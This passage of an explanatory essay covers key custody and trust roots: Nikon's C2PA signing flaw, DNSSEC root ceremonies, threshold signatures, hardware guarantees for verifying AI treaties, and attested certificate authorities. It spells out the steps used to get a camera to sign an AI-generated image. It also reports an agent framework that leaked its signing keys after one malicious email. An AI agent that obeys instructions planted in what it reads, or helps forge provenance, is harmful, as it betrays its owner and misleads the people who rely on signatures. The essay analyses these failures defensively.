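1. Horshack made an image on a camera that could not sign, and moved its memory card to one that could.
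2. He switched the signing camera to multiple exposure, which combines two pictures, and chose the image on the card as one of them.
3. He took the other picture with the lens cap on, so it was completely black and added nothing.
4. The camera signed the combination, and the official online tool accepted it.

He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The camera signed something it should not have, using a key nobody had stolen, much as DigiNotar's HSM had signed certificates for an intruder.

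Nikon suspended the service and, about two weeks after the discovery, announced that it was revoking every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this was not enough. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, and the common checking tools looked for revoked certificates only if the user told them to. When Horshack forced the check, his false pictures failed it, so the revocation itself worked. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other checking sites also kept accepting the false pictures.

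Honest photographers were also harmed, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything. C2PA uses trusted timestamps, as Sigstore does, but they would not have helped here. Nikon's certificates were unreliable from the first day, so a false picture with a timestamp from early September would have looked as valid as a genuine one.

The main weakness of a long list is still that one careless issuer endangers everyone. The list's maintainer can remove that issuer, which is the main defence. Limiting what each issuer may sign would also help. If a camera maker's CA could certify only that maker's cameras, a break-in there would not cast doubt on pictures from other makers' cameras.

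### A state or an international body

Governments already run trust roots, such as the Dutch PKIoverheid. For AI, researchers have proposed giving keys to governments so that countries can check one another's compliance with agreements on powerful AI. A treaty might, for example, forbid training runs above a certain size.

Rival states can't easily rely on a chip maker's signature for attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that even a shared data centre in a neutral country would need chips in which no supplier had hidden a weakness, and names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if nobody trusts the designer, inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time and compare each layer with the published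 design. States would also need a way to revoke the designer's key, since a designer can normally sign new firmware.

The most detailed plans concern flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A separate processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering, would monitor the chip's work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a basic version in which the assembler puts the public keys of several approving states into this processor.

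- All the approving states must sign any change to the rules.
- Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months. The chip then locks itself unless its owner has installed an update.
- If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

This would let a few governments control whether much of the world's AI hardware runs, and they could use that control against each other. With three approving states, two could refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a state could approve stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

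Supporters reply that each state's veto prevents the others from imposing new rules on it, and that the chips could always permit small computations, whatever the current rules. The flexHEG report itself concludes that states would probably do better to begin with chips that only produce evidence and cannot lock. With such chips, if one side cheated, the other could respond at once. A stolen key would also be less dangerous, since the thief could use it to lie about one country's computing but not to shut down another's.

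A single regulator with a single key would be the riskiest version, because anyone who stole the key could write licences for their own chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* therefore suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

None of this is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Existing laws rely on companies to report their own computing use. One design in the survey would spread 10,000 tiny licence checkers across each chip, with elliptic-curve signatures and public keys fixed in permanent memory. After the December warnings this looks unwise, because nobody could replace those keys later. Meanwhile, states could use methods that need no chip keys. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence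 work, which could provide some assurance with little preparation.

### Several holders

The best-known shared key is at the top of DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's domain records. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps this key in HSMs at two sites in the United States. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the coming months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must bring the physical keys to the safe-deposit boxes that hold the HSM's smartcards. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony publicly.

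In DNSSEC, each HSM contains the whole key, and the volunteers share only the power to switch the HSM on. Other systems split the signing itself. For example, a toy RSA key with *n* = 55 and *d* = 27 turns a hash of 8 into the signature 2. Anna and Ben can share this key by splitting *d* into 10, which Anna holds, and 17, which Ben holds. Anna computes 8¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 34 when divided by 55. Ben computes 8¹⁷, which leaves 13. Anyone can then multiply the two remainders, and 34 × 13 = 442 leaves a remainder of 2, the correct signature. Neither Anna nor Ben learns the other's number. Versions in which any three of five people can sign need more complex arithmetic.

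Several people who each hold a share of one key can jointly produce a threshold signature. It looks like any other signature, so existing software accepts it, but it doesn't reveal who took part. The alternative is to give each holder a complete key and count the signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this. The chip hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, and installs the firmware once enough holders have validly signed. It counts each holder only once, so one person can't meet the requirement by signing repeatedly. Separate signatures take more space, but after a misuse investigators know whose keys to examine.

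Petrie and Aarne would also let the threshold vary. A small change within agreed limits might need a simple majority, while a new version of the whole system might need nearly everyone.

Shared custody is slow and awkward, but a root key rarely has to be used quickly, because daily work can use other keys that the root signs in advance. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a DNSSEC ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so several of them sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. ICANN also signed enough keys for nine months instead of three, to avoid another meeting. This was a sensible emergency measure, carried out in public, but for a while one organisation had everything needed to use the root key.

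A shared key can still be hard to replace. ICANN planned the first change of the DNSSEC root key for October 2017, then postponed it for a year after data suggested that some networks' software had not picked up the new key.

### An authority that shows what it ran

A CA normally publishes its rules, and an auditor checks once a year whether it follows them. Hurst's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that outsiders learn little from this about the software that does the signing. The CA pays the auditor and supplies the evidence for the audit, and its systems may change thousands of times before the next audit. Hurst did some consulting for DigiNotar in the 1990s and recalls that its data centre still had concrete anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War, which did not stop an intruder from getting in through a web server.

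Hurst's alternative is described in *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises* and runs in a test version on Amazon's and Google's clouds:

1. A registration program checks the applicant, applies the CA's rules and signs an authorisation.
2. A separate signing program receives the authorisation and rechecks whatever it can verify for itself. Both programs run in protected environments, and each checks the other's attestation before they connect.
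3. An HSM holds the CA's key and signs only if the signing program matches a published version.
4. The system adds the certificate to a public log, which independent witnesses cosign.
5. The customer receives the certificate together with evidence of which programs ran and which rules they applied.

The signing program produces fresh evidence for every certificate. Most systems today attest only when they start, so their evidence can't show whether someone altered the program later.

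This would have made a break-in much harder at DigiNotar, where one password opened every CA server. It would have helped eMudhra less, because the evidence would have confirmed only that the company's faulty ceremony script ran exactly as written, though outsiders could at least have read the script. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation*, a draft by Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues (2025), proposes a common format in which an HSM can report on itself and on the keys inside it. Such a report would help show where a key is, but someone would still have to test whether the key itself is weak.

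One serious limit, which Hurst acknowledges, is that the signing program can't yet confirm independently that an applicant controls a domain. An intruder in the registration program could therefore still obtain false certificates.

The deeper problem is that the evidence depends on chip makers' keys, and researchers extracted keys of that kind in 2025. Hurst answers that these attacks show where the boundary is and what needs improving, and that the HSM, the guards and the auditors all remain in place. This is persuasive for a website CA, because someone who forged an attestation quote would still have to get into the CA's network to use it. But the argument would be circular for an authority that certifies the chips themselves, since its evidence would depend on the keys it was supposed to vouch for.

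### What sharing a key gains

Suppose each key holder has a 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The 1% is invented because nobody has good data.

If each key holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, a system that trusts any of 50 issuers has a 39.5% chance of failing that year, because the chance that all 50 avoid compromise is only 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If a signature instead requires three of five holders, an attacker must compromise at least three. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of failure is roughly 10 × 0.01³, or 0.001%.

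Most of the improvement comes from requiring several signatures, not from having fewer issuers. A system that trusts any one of five issuers would still fail in 4.9% of years, only eight times less often than one that trusts any one of 50. Requiring signatures from three of the five would then make failure about 5,000 times less likely.

Requiring all five might seem safer still, but holders also lose keys, fall ill or refuse to cooperate. If each has a 1% chance per year of being unable to sign, the figures are:

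| Signatures needed from five holders | Thieves get enough keys | Too few holders can sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| Three | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Five | 0.00000001% | 4.9% |

These figures also assume that the holders replace their keys every year. If they don't, a thief can collect keys over several years. Over ten years without replacement, each holder's chance of a theft rises to 9.6%, and the chance that a thief collects three of the five keys rises to about 0.75%, compared with 0.01% if the holders replace their keys every year.

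### Holders who fail together

The risk for three of five holders is tiny only because the calculation assumes that thefts are independent. In practice, the holders usually have something in common. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that one flaw exposes all five keys, the total risk is about 0.101%, roughly 100 times the original figure. Adding holders hardly helps, because requiring five signatures from nine holders almost eliminates the risk from independent thefts but leaves the 0.1% risk from a shared flaw.

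Software is the most likely shared cause of failure. Five holders who use the same HSM model depend on the same firmware, and a faulty key ceremony script can give them all weak keys at once. They may also share an algorithm, as Sigstore's root holders did with P-256.

Shared staff are harder to spot. Suppose a system requires three of five keys, but three of the holders work for the same company, and an intruder who breaks into that company gets all three of their keys. If the company has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the system is no safer than a single key kept there. The same is true if five organisations pay one contractor to look after their keys.

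A court or intelligence agency can use the law to compel every key holder within its reach, without breaking into anything. ICANN's volunteers come from many countries, but both of its sites are in the United States. Choosing holders in different countries helps, unless their governments cooperate closely.

Long trust lists have a similar weakness. Fifty issuers that run the same software may all fail at once, and removing one of them would then achieve little. Key holders could use equipment from different makers and check one another's public keys with separate programs. This costs more and adds code that could contain mistakes, so it is worth doing for a root key but probably not for every key beneath it.

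### Models, agents and chips

**Model signing** is well suited to a maker's signature combined with shared custody. A laboratory releases few models, so it can gather three of five key holders for each one. Recording each signature in a public log would cause little delay. In a test of signed software packages, Fotiou and colleagues found that entries typically appeared in the public log Rekor about 12 minutes after submission.

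Agents need too many credentials for people to approve each one. A trust list of many issuers makes more sense here, with each issuer limited to its own domain and a shared offline key for emergencies. The largest login providers could also adopt a design like Hurst's, because software can produce evidence for every token without waiting for a ceremony.

An attacker can misuse an agent's signing key without stealing it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) notes that a widely used agent framework leaked its keys after a single malicious email. Keeping the keys in hardware would have prevented the leak, but the hardware can't distinguish a request the owner wants from one an attacker has planted in something the agent read. The paper therefore proposes putting five layers of checks in front of the hardware to compare each request with what the owner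 committed to beforehand.

For **compute attestation**, the chipmaker has to certify its own chips, but it could split control of its root key among holders outside the company. That would make it harder for one government or a few employees to certify a chip that doesn't exist. For a treaty, states would want their own signatures on the firmware, together with inspections that don't depend on the chip.

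Experts disagree most about treaties. Petrie and Aarne want a case that permanently disables a chip when someone tampers with it, at least where states need guarantees about future use. Ansari argues that tampering need only leave visible traces, as with the seals and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check nuclear material. The flexHEG reports also leave open whether each major power should have a veto or a large majority should be able to overrule one. A veto protects a state from its rivals, but it lets the government most tolerant of risk block a new safety rule.

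Petrie and Aarne hoped to see monitoring devices in large data centres by 2027, mostly by adding them to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a research problem. The longer estimate looks more realistic, and any keys built into those chips will have to stay trustworthy well into the 2030s.
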